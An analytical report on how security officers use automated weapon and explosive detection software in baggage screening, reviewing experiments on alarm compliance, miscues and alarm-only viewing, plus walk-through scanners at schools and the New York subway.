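The students improved with the software but still did worse than the officers. Officers had a *d′* of 2.31 on average, compared with 1.32 for the students, and did about equally well with and without the software. Three of the 15 officers who could use it never switched it on.

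Officers nevertheless complied with 76% of the alarms, while students complied with only 58%. The researchers note that almost exactly 76% of the alarms were correct, and infer that experience helps officers estimate how reliable such software is. A simpler explanation is that officers were better at seeing the guns and knives. Anyone who rejected every bag that contained a weapon, and no others, would also comply with about 76% of the alarms, without any opinion of the software. The students' lower compliance may also reflect weapons they failed to recognise even inside a frame.

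Students also overruled the software more often than officers did when it reported no item. The software was always right in these cases, but students rejected 12% of the bags and officers 4%. The researchers had told participants only that the software might sometimes fail. If inexperience led to obedience, one would expect students to have overruled it less often than officers.

Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that officers used the software to confirm their own decisions, while students used it as a guide. They did not ask participants how they used the software, and the comparison of compliance included only 12 officers. But the idea fits earlier results for explosives, where the software helped officers with less than a year in the job much more than experienced ones.

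Students who trusted the software more complied with it more, as in the general research, but officers' trust did not predict their compliance. With only 12 officers, the study could easily have missed a real link, but the larger 2022 experiment didn't find one either among the 59 officers who completed a questionnaire. Asking officers whether they trust the software is therefore a poor way to find out whether they act on its alarms.

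### How far people fall short of the ideal

People can avoid both extremes and still use an alarm badly. The question is how well they could do if they combined their own judgement with the software's in the best possible way. If the two make independent errors, signal detection theory gives an upper limit for their joint sensitivity:

*d′*(joint) = √(*d′*(person)² + *d′*(software)²)

Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, compared people's performance with several statistical models of how a person might use an aid's verdict. Participants looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images, with and without a written verdict from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their performance came closest to the worst-performing model, in which a person adopts the aid's verdict half the time.

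Copying an aid on only a random share of images wastes some of its benefit. Suppose someone is right on 80% of images alone and the aid is right on 93%. If they copy the aid on a random half of the images and judge the rest themselves, they will be right on 86.5%. Copying it every time would give 93%, and overruling it only when the image clearly showed it to be wrong would do better still.

The model describes how well people performed, but not necessarily what they did. An officer who deferred to the aid half the time would confirm at least half of all false alarms, but the officers in the 2022 experiment confirmed 8% to 13%. Officers could perform equally poorly by doubting the aid too much on some images and too little on others.

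Zhou's experiment with simulated subway bags and object alarms, published in July 2026, allows a similar comparison. Zhou estimated that most participants would have had a *d′* of about 2 without help. The table compares their performance when they had a simple "danger" or "safe" alarm to the theoretical limit.

| Software right on | *d′* of the software alone | *d′* of person and software together | Upper limit for the two together |
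|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of images | 1.05 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 80% of images | 1.68 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 90% of images | 2.56 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

With the weakest software, participants seem to have done slightly worse than they would have done alone. With the two better versions, they did better than either the person or the software alone, and came fairly close to the limit. This is a more favourable result than Boskemper and colleagues found. But the groups were very small, and Zhou did not test anyone without the software, so the comparison depends heavily on the estimate of 2. The limit is also too high for a real checkpoint, because officers and software tend to make the same mistakes on unclear images.

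### Why the results differ

Differences in software reliability explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Zhou's participants knew how reliable their software was. In interviews, those using the 70% version said they had little confidence in it and had to rely on their own judgement, while those using the 90% version were willing to follow its advice. Both attitudes were sensible, but compliance depends on the PPV, which stays low at an airport even with reliable software. This makes the cry-wolf effect more likely.

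| Study | People | What the software marked | Images with such an item | Alarms that were right | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2019 | 30 officers, 30 students | Guns and knives | 50% | About 75% | Students improved, officers did not |
| Hügli and colleagues, 2020 | 122 officers | Explosives | About 9% | 30% or 50% | Officers dismissed about half the true alarms on bare explosives with a 20% false alarm rate |
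| Boskemper and colleagues, 2021 | Participants in three experiments | Knives | Varied | Depended on the share of images with a knife | People did about as well as if they had copied the aid half the time |
| Huegli and colleagues, 2022 | 98 officers | Bombs | 4% | 26% | Officers dismissed 42% to 54% of true alarms |
| Huegli and colleagues, 2025 | 99 officers | Bombs | 12% | 60% | Officers dismissed at most about 13% of true alarms |
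| Zhou, 2026 | 18 students | Guns, knives, scissors and cutters | 30% | 50% to 79% | People added less as the software improved |

(The 9% for the 2020 study follows from the hit rates, false alarm rates and PPVs that CASRA reports.)

Expertise lets officers clear false alarms on objects they recognise, but it also gives them the confidence to overrule true alarms on unfamiliar objects.

Time pressure is a weaker explanation for the airport results. Officers in the 2025 experiment typically took less than four of their 15 seconds to reject a bag with a bomb, so the limit can't have forced many decisions. Tighter limits do seem to matter. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), participants had either 5 or 10 seconds for each image. Detection was worse under time pressure, and an aid that was right 85% of the time had a negative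 effect overall. IATA once recommended a five-second limit for conventional machines. Software may therefore help officers less when the queue is long than laboratory results would suggest, even if the official limit is generous.

The largest difference between the laboratory and the airport is the prevalence of threats. Even with projected images and covert tests, only about 1% to 2% of the images an officer sees contain a real or simulated explosive, according to CASRA. At that prevalence, only about 4% to 8% of the alarms from the typical version in the 2020 study would be right, instead of 30%. If officers comply less when the PPV is lower, officers at work will dismiss a larger share of true alarms than officers in the experiments did. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes a general reluctance among officers to report rare threats, which also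 suggests that they would dismiss more true alarms at work.

Some evidence suggests that prevalence has little effect on how well people use an aid. Boskemper and colleagues varied prevalence between their experiments, and participants used the aid about equally badly each time. But experiments can't easily reproduce a threat so rare that an officer may never see one in a whole career, so this result doesn't settle what happens at an airport. Unrealistically high prevalence can help explain why participants in some experiments readily accept advice, but it gives no reason to doubt the cry-wolf effect, which should be stronger where threats are rarer.

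### Alarms on guns and knives

Nearly all the evidence from professional officers concerns explosives alarms. The exceptions are a limited guide to APID at work because Chavaillaz and colleagues used greyscale images, half of which contained a weapon, and Zhou tested students. Neither study shows how often an experienced officer on a CT lane dismisses a true knife alarm.

CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) announced in June 2025 that officers had completed an eye-tracking experiment, with and without APID, and that results would follow after data analysis. *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening* (2025) covers officers' understanding of APID and their trust in it, but this may reveal little about compliance if trust predicts it as poorly as in the earlier experiments. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection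 in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) notes that many vendors make great claims for their products and that performance and testing standards still need to be clarified.

Until better data arrive, the explosives studies allow a cautious prediction about guns and knives. Officers usually recognise guns quickly, so they should seldom dismiss a true gun alarm and should easily clear a false one. Knives, however, were among the harder items for officers to find in the 2020 study, as were bare explosives, for which officers dismissed half of the true alarms. If many knife alarms turn out to be pens, officers could also dismiss a true alarm for a knife whose outline is unclear.

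Eye tracking could show why officers dismiss correct alarms. If an officer looks at a knife for two seconds and still takes it for a pen, the problem is recognition, and training or a better image might help. More practice at recognising knives would probably not help an officer who barely glances at the area the alarm marks, because that officer has stopped taking the alarm seriously.

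## Items the alarm did not mark

An officer can judge an alarm correctly and still let a weapon through. Suppose the software draws a frame around a block of cheese but not around a knife in the same bag. The officer recognises the cheese, dismisses the alarm and releases the bag. A frame like this is called a miscue. Explosives detection systems (EDS) inevitably produce some miscues, because they can raise a false alarm on any bag, including one that contains a knife.

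### How a frame can shorten the search

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes Guided Search, a classic model in which people look at one object after another, starting with those that resemble the target, until they find the target or give up. An alarm's frame draws the officer to one object first. It may also make the officer stop sooner, because the job can feel finished once the alarm is resolved.

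Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, tested whether people stop searching sooner. They analysed data from 163 people who looked for a T among rotated Ls, on a background that imitated breast tissue in a mammogram. A third of the images contained a T. One group saw no marks. For a second group, a red circle marked the T in 75% of the images that had one, and an L in the other 25%. For a third group, the circle marked the T only 25% of the time. Both groups with circles also saw them on half of the images without a T.

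Overall, people found 78% of the Ts with the more accurate circles and 63% without any marks. But when one of these circles was around the wrong letter, they found only 42%. They also gave up on images with a circle but no T after 3.3 seconds instead of 4.4. The less accurate circles did not cause these problems, and people found 62% of the Ts that those circles did not mark.

Most of the time saved did not depend on seeing a circle. People with the more accurate circles gave up after 3.5 seconds even on images that had none, so they seem to have searched less in general. (Images without a circle never contained a T for these groups, which might have encouraged the habit, but participants guessed that a fair number did.)

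Giving up early was partly sensible. When a circle marked the wrong letter, the chance of a T elsewhere was 20% with the more accurate circles and 43% with the less accurate ones. These figures follow from the design; the paper gives 12.5% and 37.5%, which are shares of all circles, including those that were correct. At a checkpoint, the chance of a weapon elsewhere in the bag is tiny.

Eye tracking supports the idea that marks narrow the search. In an experiment by Drew and colleagues (2012), which Moher and colleagues summarise, people looked at less of the image when it had marks on it. But they did not decide any faster, so they may have spent more time on the marked areas.

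Time pressure can also narrow the search. Rieger and colleagues had participants uncover each bag image piece by piece with a mouse, to measure how much of it they inspected. When the bag was harmless, participants with 5 seconds uncovered less of the image than those with 10. An officer who spends most of the available time on the alarm's frame similarly has less time to inspect the rest of the bag.

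### Miscues in a test with airport officers

The best evidence on professional officers is the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues. They recruited 112 officers from one airport and analysed the results of 99, after excluding seven with unusually low detection rates and six who had not finished. Each officer practised on 66 images with feedback and then inspected 534 more, with up to 15 seconds for each. Of those 534 bags, 24% contained a single threat: 64 had a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife.

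The simulated EDS marked 48 of the bombs, a hit rate of 75%. It also put 32 wrong frames on other bags, a false alarm rate of 7%. Officers knew these rates. They also knew that a frame could be a miscue, but not how often this happened. The researchers randomly assigned the officers to three groups, which differed only in where the wrong frames appeared.

| Group | Wrong frames on harmless bags | Wrong frames on bags with a gun | Wrong frames on bags with a knife | Bombs found |
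|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 | 93% |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 | 92% |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 | 90% |

Officers in the two groups with miscues found fewer knives than officers in the group without them. The difference was about 8 percentage points, or two to three of the 32 knives. The effect was weaker for guns, which are larger and vary less in shape. Only the group with both kinds of error found significantly fewer guns than the group with false alarms only.

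Bomb detection did not differ significantly. This is reassuring about officers' use of correct alarms, but it doesn't show that wrong frames are harmless to bomb detection, because no bag with a bomb had one.

The 8-point difference probably understates the effect of a single miscue. In the group with miscues only, half of the knife bags had a wrong frame. If those bags account for the whole difference, a miscue lowered the chance of finding the knife by about 16 points. In the group with both errors, only a quarter of the knife bags had a wrong frame, so the same calculation gives about 32 points.

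Surprisingly, half as many miscues did as much damage. Huegli and colleagues suggest that officers who saw only miscues learned that a wrong frame meant there was something else to find, while officers who saw both kinds of error couldn't rely on that. This is plausible, and would make the mixed group the better guide to a real lane, where there is usually nothing else to find after a wrong frame. But each group had only about 33 officers, so chance could also explain the result.

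It is also unclear why a frame for explosives should affect the search for knives. Colour may be part of the reason. Officers look for orange when they suspect plastic explosive and for blue or black when they suspect a gun or knife, and searching for two colours at once is harder than searching for one. The effect also fits earlier research described in *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, a thesis on spotting threats in a simulated military task. That research found that marking some targets helps people find them but can worsen their performance on other tasks they are doing at the same time.

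Huegli and colleagues think that officers may have stopped searching after a miscue, but they did not track eye movements. The groups took about equally long to decide, but this is weak evidence against early stopping because the researchers used each officer's median time. At most 32 of the 406 images of harmless bags had a frame, so stopping early on those would barely have changed the median.

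### How many knives this could cost

A real EDS would produce fewer miscues than the simulated one, which put wrong frames on a quarter of the knife bags in one affected group and half in the other. If a machine with a 7% false alarm rate raises false alarms as often on bags with knives as on other bags, about 7 in 100 knife bags will have a miscue. If each miscue lowers the chance of finding the knife by 16 to 32 percentage points, officers would miss one or two extra knives in every 100. At a false alarm rate of 20%, they would miss three to six extra.

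Huegli and colleagues expect a larger effect at checkpoints because threats are much rarer there. The experiment with letters gives some reason to expect a smaller one, since circles that were usually wrong stopped doing harm. But those circles often appeared when there was a T elsewhere, so people had good reason to keep searching. At a checkpoint, nearly all frames are wrong and nearly all bags are harmless, and neither experiment reproduced that combination.

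The scoring may also have made miscues look worse than they would be in practice. Officers had to click on the prohibited item for the bag to count as a hit, so an officer who rejected a bag containing a knife because of the cheese the alarm had framed scored a miss. At an airport, that bag would have gone to the search table, where someone might have found the knife.

### Why the researchers still want every alarm searched

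The same officers complied much less often with wrong alarms than with correct ones, which Huegli and colleagues took as evidence against complacency. Compliance was lowest in the group where every wrong alarm was a miscue.

The low compliance with miscues also has a simpler explanation. Officers complied by rejecting the bag and clicking on the framed object. An officer who spotted the gun or knife would click on that instead, which counted as not complying. For the group that had only false alarms, those bags contained no real weapon to click on.

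We can also learn little about the rest of the search from compliance. An officer who correctly dismisses the frame around the cheese hasn't complied with the alarm, but may still miss the knife. False alarms can therefore cause officers to miss knives even when the officers recognise the alarms as false. Teaching officers to be more sceptical of frames would not solve this, because they would still have to look at each frame before rejecting it.

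Telling people to ignore the marks may partly help. Moher and colleagues describe an experiment by Kunar and Watson (2023) in which this instruction reduced the errors that wrong marks caused, but participants still relied on the marks too much.

Miscues therefore strengthen the case for searching every bag with an explosives alarm, as Huegli and colleagues recommend, because the bag gets another check even if the officer misses the knife. They argue that airports could do this without extra staff if CT scanners and software for other items keep false alarms very low.

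Officers would still have to inspect the whole image, because search staff can resolve an explosives alarm with a trace test, which does not detect knives. If the officer at the screen sees a possible knife, they need to tell the search officer about it as well as about the cheese that the alarm marked.

The experiment also shows that officers can find items the software did not frame. Even if the lowest-scoring group found every marked bomb, it must also have found about 60% of the 16 that the software missed.

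### Why students did worse

According to the summary by Huegli and colleagues, students in an experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005) looked for knives in greyscale images of bags, with an aid that marked the suspected knife. Correct marks helped them, especially when the aid was highly reliable. When the aid marked something else (a miscue), they did much worse and missed most of the knives.

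Lack of training can't be the whole explanation, because Huegli and colleagues also cite studies of experts reading medical images, in which wrong marks did more harm than in their own experiment. Those medical images were black and white, like the bag images the students saw, and the researchers suspect that colour protected the airport officers by making prohibited items easier to spot.

Another difference, which may matter more, is that the students and the medical experts used aids that marked the very thing they were looking for. With such an aid, the lack of a mark in an area suggests that the target is not there. An EDS frame carries no information about knives, so officers have no good reason to assume that the rest of the bag is free of them. No experiment has separated this explanation from the other two.

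A frame around a suspected object can cause tunnel vision, but replacing it with a general warning could lose more correct detections than it saves. Goh (2005), in *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance*, compared a circle around the suspected object with a border around the whole image. Participants relied on the circle more appropriately than on the border, and they spent more time inspecting the target when it was circled.

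### Software that marks guns and knives itself

Automated prohibited items detection (APID) will often give the knife next to the cheese its own frame. An officer who looks at both frames is much more likely to find it. Software with a 90% hit rate would leave one knife in ten unmarked, and miscues could affect only those knives.

For the unmarked knives, though, the effect could be larger than the one Huegli and colleagues measured. Like the students' aid, APID marks the kinds of item the officer is looking for. Its alarms are also probably right more often than EDS alarms, and in the experiment with letters, only the more accurate circles did harm. An airport could find more knives in total after installing APID while its officers became worse at finding the ones the software missed.

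The experiments with such software don't show how large this effect is. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, the aid sometimes framed the wrong object, but the officers' overall *d′* combines those images with all the others. *Some cues are more equal than others*, by Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, tested 120 students with an aid that framed guns and knives. The aid missed some of these weapons, but it put wrong frames only on harmless bags. Zhou did not test miscues separately either.

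CASRA's eye-tracking experiment on APID, which measured how long officers looked at threats, could help. In mid-2026, however, CASRA's website still described the findings as forthcoming, and its publication list included no paper on the experiment.

When the results appear, where officers look after checking a frame will matter more for unmarked items than how long they spend on marked threats. *Errors in visual search*, a 2025 eye-tracking study, separates two kinds of miss by how close people's eyes came to the target. In a search error they never looked near it, and in a recognition error they looked but did not recognise it. If officers with APID make more search errors on unmarked knives, the frames are causing them to stop searching too early. More recognition errors would point to a different problem, such as officers doubting their own judgement when the software has marked nothing.

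### When the first item is real

An officer may also stop searching too soon after a correct alarm. For example, the officer may confirm that the alarm has framed a pair of scissors and miss a knife in the same bag. Research on visual search shows that people who find one target often miss a second, even when the first isn't highlighted. According to a 2021 review cited by Huegli and colleagues, they miss it more often when it looks different from the first.

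There is therefore good reason to expect the same with APID, but the officers' experiment could not test this because no bag contained two prohibited items, and an officer who had found one had no reason to keep looking.

If a screening officer confirms the scissors an alarm marked but misses a knife in the same bag, the consequences are usually less serious than after a miscue, because the bag is searched instead of returned to its owner. The knife gets through only if the search officer also stops looking after finding the scissors. IATA advises emptying the bag layer by layer, which guards against this if staff continue after finding the item the screening officer described.

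Checking the rest of the image still matters for the safety of the search staff, who would handle a bag with scissors differently if they knew it also contained a gun.

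## Showing the officer only the flagged bags

When the software mistakes a pen for a knife, the officer can correct it and may notice a real knife elsewhere in the image. Under alarm-only viewing, however, an officer can't catch a knife in a bag that raised no alarm, because the officer never sees the image. This saves the airport the time its officers would have spent on those images.

### What the second look finds

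In the earlier example, 20 of 10,000 bags contained a prohibited item. The software marked 18 of them and 499 harmless bags, and the officer cleared 5% of the true alarms and 90% of the false ones. Suppose that an officer who views every image also finds half of the items the software missed and sends 3% of the unmarked harmless bags to search, about the rate for the harder images in the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues.

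| | Officer views every image | Alarm-only viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Images viewed | 10,000 | 517 |
| Share of viewed bags with an item | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| Items found | 18.1 of 20 | 17.1 of 20 |
| Total hit rate | 90.5% | 85.5% |
| Unneeded searches | 334 | 50 |

Officers who see only the flagged bags miss one more item. To find it, the officer has to view 9,483 more images, which takes about 13 hours at five seconds each, and the search staff have to open 284 more harmless bags. If a search takes two minutes of staff time, the extra viewing and searching together take as long as about 680 unneeded searches. That is a lot of staff time to spend finding a forgotten pocket knife, but very little if the item is a gun.

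An officer who sees fewer images might judge each one better. Let *H* be the software's hit rate, *m* the share of unmarked items that an officer finds when viewing everything, and *b* the share of true alarms that the officer wrongly clears. The total hit rate with every image viewed is

*H*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *H*)*m*,

and alarm-only viewing keeps only the first term. To make up the loss, *b* has to fall by (1 − *H*)*m* / *H*. In the example this is 5.6 percentage points, more than the whole 5%, so even a perfect officer could not do it. With a hit rate of 80%, *b* would have to fall by 12.5 points. That is conceivable for the officers in the 2022 experiment, who dismissed about half of the true alarms, but they would have to improve a great deal.

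Under alarm-only viewing, the total hit rate can never exceed the software's own. The companies that gave CASRA hit rates for APID software reported slightly higher ones for guns than for knives, so knives would probably account for more of the unseen misses. For bombs, the limit could matter even more. Officers in the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues found at least 90% of the bombs, but could not have found more than 75% if they had seen only the marked images. (That experiment imitated a two-view machine, and the CT scanners now sold for alarm-only viewing may well do better.)

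*m* is the least certain number. In the same experiment, officers found at least about 60% of the unmarked bombs, but a quarter of the bags contained a threat and everyone knew it was a test. In Moher and colleagues' experiment with letters, people who had fairly accurate marks searched less carefully even in images without marks. If officers on a real lane do the same, *m* could be far below one half. If *m* were 10%, the second look would find one item in every 50,000 bags, and would be justified only if a miss were at least as bad as about 3,400 unneeded searches.

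### What the law permits and what Europe has approved

The European Commission's published rule allows alarm-only viewing on EDS equipment, though it does not use that term. It requires either an officer to view each image or APID software to analyse it. On a conventional X-ray machine, an officer must view every image.

Read literally, the rule allows more images to go unviewed than most descriptions of alarm-only viewing suggest. If the EDS raises an alarm and the APID software does not, staff must screen the bag again by another method, but they do not have to view its image first. A trace test might then clear the bag of explosives without anyone having looked for a knife. An airport can avoid this by having officers view the image whenever either system raises an alarm.

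In April 2026, Smiths Detection announced European certification of its APID software for one of its CT scanners and said in the heading that this "clears the way for alarm‑only screening". The company said the software lets officers skip routine image review and concentrate on bags that need intervention. It published no hit rate, false alarm rate or trial result.

The certification covers less than the announcement suggests. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body that tests security equipment, publishes a list of approved products. On 28 July, the list contained two APID products (ECAC, 2026). SeeTrue's was first listed on 7 January and Smiths Detection's on 10 April. Both meet Standard 1, one of the three EU standards for this software. Each entry specifies the scanner model, algorithm version and trays, but gives no error rates and does not mention alarm-only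 viewing. The approval therefore shows that the software met a confidential detection standard, but not how well a checkpoint performs when officers view only the flagged images.

National approvals leave the same gap. Passenger Terminal Today's *Netherlands approves Smiths Detection's automated detection algorithm* reported that TNO, a Dutch research organisation, had tested the software before its approval in October 2024, but gave no rates. When Germany certified the software, Smiths Detection called the certificate a path to alarm-only viewing. On its product page, *APIDS*, the company writes that the software "will in future enable" alarm-only viewing.

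In January, SeeTrue (2026) said that airports already using its certified algorithm with "Image on Alarm Only", its name for alarm-only viewing, had seen "immediate gains in throughput and operational efficiency". It named no airport and gave no figures. Higher throughput is easy to believe, since officers have fewer images to look at, but the airports would find it much harder to notice any drop in detection.

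### The Nashville demonstration

SeeTrue announced on 16 June 2026 that the TSA and a DHS laboratory had also demonstrated this arrangement, called Image on Alarm Only, at Nashville airport, in what the company called a field operational assessment of cabin baggage screening. The laboratory had selected SeeTrue's software for evaluation in May 2023, and an earlier demonstration took place at Harry Reid airport in Las Vegas.

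SeeTrue did not say how many bags went through the lane, how often the software raised an alarm or whether it missed anything. It also did not say whether bags without an alarm were actually returned to their owners without an officer viewing the images. In a cautious trial, a second officer would have viewed those images, which would also have produced the most useful data. Neither the TSA nor DHS appears to have published results.

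SeeTrue's July announcement of TSA certification describes software that presents its results to the officer, but it doesn't mention showing officers only flagged images. US airports may have the software without limiting officers to those images.

The US already screens checked bags this way, and no person is involved until the scanner's algorithm flags something, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Such a system can therefore run at scale, but this is weaker evidence that it would work for cabin bags. Checked baggage screening only has to find bombs, because passengers can't reach a gun or knife in the hold. The software at a cabin checkpoint has to recognise many more kinds of item before officers can safely ignore the bags it doesn't flag.

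### Two ways of dividing the bags

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the only published comparison with real checkpoint decisions, in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*. They ran a detection model on the 33,819 hub-airport images described earlier, which more than 100 officers had already judged at work. They then combined the model's decisions with the officers' in two ways.

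Alarm-only viewing is the "clear-priority" arrangement, in which the software's clearances are final and officers view only the images it rejected. "Reject-priority" makes the software's rejections final instead, so officers view only the images it cleared. No officer worked under either arrangement.

Huang and colleagues report that clear-priority found 96.1% of the contraband, the same as the software alone, but their own counts contradict this. The software correctly rejected 840 images that officers had cleared. Under clear-priority, the officer makes the final decision on those images, yet the paper counts all 840 as caught. Applying the officers' recorded decisions gives a hit rate of 86.3%, which is lower than the officers' own. The table uses the corrected figure.

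| Arrangement | Images officers view | Contraband images rejected | Harmless images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 33,819 | 7,787 (90.3%) | 1,224 (4.9%) |
| Software alone | 0 | 8,288 (96.1%) | 4,952 (19.7%) |
| Reject-priority | 20,579 | 8,627 (100%) | 5,697 (22.6%) |
| Clear-priority, corrected | 13,240 | 7,448 (86.3%) | 479 (1.9%) |

Reject-priority reaches 100% only because the tally contains no item that both officers and software missed, and staff would have to open more than a fifth of the harmless bags. Under clear-priority, officers would view 61% fewer images and make 61% fewer needless rejections than officers working alone. But a bag is stopped only if the software flags it and the officer agrees, so clear-priority misses the 339 items that officers had caught and the software had not.

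Officers took 199 hours to view all the images. Huang and colleagues give totals of 122 hours for reject-priority and 79 for clear-priority, but these are almost certainly estimates, because both match a simple calculation of 21.2 seconds for every image that officers view plus about an hour for the software. Flagged images probably take longer than average to judge, in which case clear-priority would save less time than estimated. The paper's averages of 8.1 seconds per image for reject-priority and 6.0 for clear-priority count many bags twice, once for the software and once for the officer. Counting each bag once gives averages of 13.0 and 8.4 seconds.

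How many images are left for officers depends heavily on the high share of contraband in this set. If only one bag in a thousand contained contraband, clear-priority would leave officers with about 20% of the images instead of 39%, and reject-priority would leave them with 80%.

The items the software missed matter more than these percentages. Power banks made up 82% of the images that officers rejected. Another 144 images, or 1.6%, were in a "rare" group that included knives, tools and mercury. All of the software's rejections were in the five common groups, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it was worse than officers at recognising rare contraband. The software therefore probably missed many of those 144 images. An airport that adopted clear-priority with this software could save most of its officers' viewing time and still catch power banks, but it could also let more knives through.

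Huang and colleagues, who all worked for a Beijing technology company, recommend reject-priority for airports. They recommend clear-priority only where speed matters more, such as in parcel depots and busy railways, and warn that it could make officers less vigilant and too dependent on the software. The companies selling alarm-only viewing to airports are recommending clear-priority there.

### Fatigue and the prevalence effect

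The best argument for alarm-only viewing is that people are bad at spotting things that are rarely there. TSA testing also found the work tiring, according to CDO Magazine. On a lane with 200 bags an hour, the officer in the example would see about 10 images an hour and could spend a minute on each without delaying many travellers.

Whether officers get that extra time depends on how the airport uses the software. One officer could view the flagged images from five lanes in 26 minutes of each hour, even at 30 seconds an image. Smiths Detection lists lower operating costs and help with staff shortages among the software's benefits. If an airport uses it mainly to employ fewer officers, those who remain may have little more time for a doubtful image than they have now.

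Even an alert officer is likely to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Two plausible reasons are that people give up sooner, because searching longer almost never turns up a target, and that they demand stronger evidence before they report anything.

Demanding stronger evidence is partly reasonable, as the search threshold from earlier shows. With *c* and *L* as before and *p* as the share of viewed bags with an item, the officer should search when the image is at least

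((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*c* / *L*)

times as likely to come from a bag with an item as from a harmless one. Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 searches. When 0.2% of bags contain an item, the image has to be about five times as likely to come from a bag with an item. At 3.5%, about 0.28 times is enough. If the evidence varies equally in both kinds of bag, an ideal officer with a sensitivity (*d′*) of 2 would find 58% of the items at the lower prevalence and 95% at the higher one. The same officer would also send 36% of the harmless bags to search instead of 4%.

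Alarm-only viewing would not necessarily raise officers' hit rate from 58% to 95%, because an officer who views every image can already see which ones have a frame. A flagged bag has a 3.5% chance of containing an item whether or not the officer has just looked at 19 unflagged ones, so removing the other images doesn't help an officer who uses that information properly.

Real officers may not use it properly, in which case alarm-only viewing could help. If their cut-off depends on how rarely they find anything, they should be more willing to search in a lane where one image in 29 contains an item than in a lane where one in 500 does. The experiments by Hügli and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because compliance followed the share of alarms that are right, which alarm-only viewing doesn't change. The officer would still dismiss about 28 false alarms for every true one, with no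 other images in between, which could even strengthen the cry-wolf effect.

### Practice with ordinary bags and the list of items

To clear an alarm well, an officer has to recognise the harmless object inside the frame. Officers learn what chargers, wash bags and bag supports look like partly by seeing thousands of them in ordinary luggage. If they viewed only flagged bags, they would see mostly the objects that confuse the software. They might become very good at recognising zips and metal pens, but slower to notice when something else in a bag is out of place.

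No published experiment seems to have measured this loss. It may be small for officers with ten years on the job, who have already seen many bags, and larger for recruits who never work any other way. It would matter most when the software fails and officers who are out of practice have to view every bag.

Alarm-only viewing also makes the checkpoint dependent on the types of item that the software has been trained to recognise, whereas an officer can stop a bag because something in it looks wrong. When a new kind of weapon appears, a supervisor can describe it to officers at the start of a shift, but developers need time to collect images and train a new version of the software. That version also needs approval, because ECAC lists each algorithm by its version. Until then, officers who see only flagged images have little chance of spotting the new weapon themselves.

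### What would settle the question

An airport can't tell from ordinary traffic which arrangement is safer, because nobody knows which bags contained an item that everyone missed. Searching random unflagged bags by hand wouldn't help much. In the example, about one in 4,700 of these bags contains an item, so an airport would have to open thousands to find a single miss.

Covert tests with known items would work better. An airport could send the same test bags through lanes that use each arrangement, over enough months for officers to get used to the work. To have an 80% chance of detecting the five-point difference in the example, it would need about 660 test bags per arrangement, which is a lot for one airport but feasible for a national authority. For each item that gets through, testers should record whether the software failed to mark it or an officer cleared it after the software marked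 it, because the two failures need different remedies.

The lanes where officers still view everything would show how many unmarked items they find in normal service, which is *m*, the value the comparison depends on. If it is close to zero for every type of item, officers can stop viewing unflagged bags with little loss. If officers still find many of the bombs or guns that the software misses, the airport should keep them viewing every bag, even if they find few pocket knives. The results therefore have to be separated by type of item, because an average dominated by pocket knives and scissors, or by power banks, could make alarm-only viewing look safe when it isn't.

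## Alarms at schools, venues and transit stations

At a school door or stadium gate, the guard who responds to an alarm usually has no image of what is inside the bag. People walk between two sensor posts with their bags on their shoulders. If the system detects something like a weapon, a screen shows an ordinary camera image of the person with a box around, for example, the right hip or the backpack. The guard can see that the alarm is for the backpack, but not whether a laptop or a gun set it off.

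An airport officer can look at the framed part of the image, recognise a zip and clear the alarm without touching the bag. A guard at a walk-through scanner can't check an alarm this way and has to search to resolve it properly, but still decides where to look and how thoroughly.

Evolv Express, the best-known scanner of this kind in the United States, uses low-frequency fields (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Evolv says it has partnered with more than 1,300 school buildings.

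### From the alert to the search

Few schools or venues publish their procedures, but the usual sequence is roughly as follows. People walk through at a normal pace and stop only if the system detects something. A guard then takes the person aside and searches only the region marked on the screen. The guard removes whatever probably caused the alarm and sends the person and the bag through again. If the scanner doesn't alarm again, the removed item was probably the cause; otherwise, something else is still triggering it.

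A tired guard is more likely to skip the second pass than any other step. The guard opens the backpack, sees a laptop, and closes the bag because laptops often set off the scanner, but a gun under the laptop would have produced a box in the same place.

Some schools try to prevent alarms set off by harmless items. When Baltimore City tested Evolv scanners in six high schools in 2023, students had to take their Chromebooks out of their bags before walking through, according to WMAR-2 News' *Weapons detection system eyed by Baltimore City Schools accused of over-promising*. Evolv has also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff can divert harmless items by hand. Either way, someone has to check the items that bypass the scanner, much as staff do at an old metal detector.

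### Twelve knives in the New York subway

In July 2024, New York police began a 30-day pilot of Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations. Mayor Eric Adams had promised for months to publish the results, and the police released them in a four-sentence statement after repeated requests from City & State (2024). In 2,749 scans, police recovered 12 knives and no guns, and counted 118 false positives.

If every knife set off an alarm, there were 130 alarms, 12 of them for knives, and the PPV was 9%. The PPV for guns was zero, but with so few alarms the long-run figure could be as high as about 2%. The police reported false positives as 4.29% of all scans, which is almost the same as the rate among people without a weapon.

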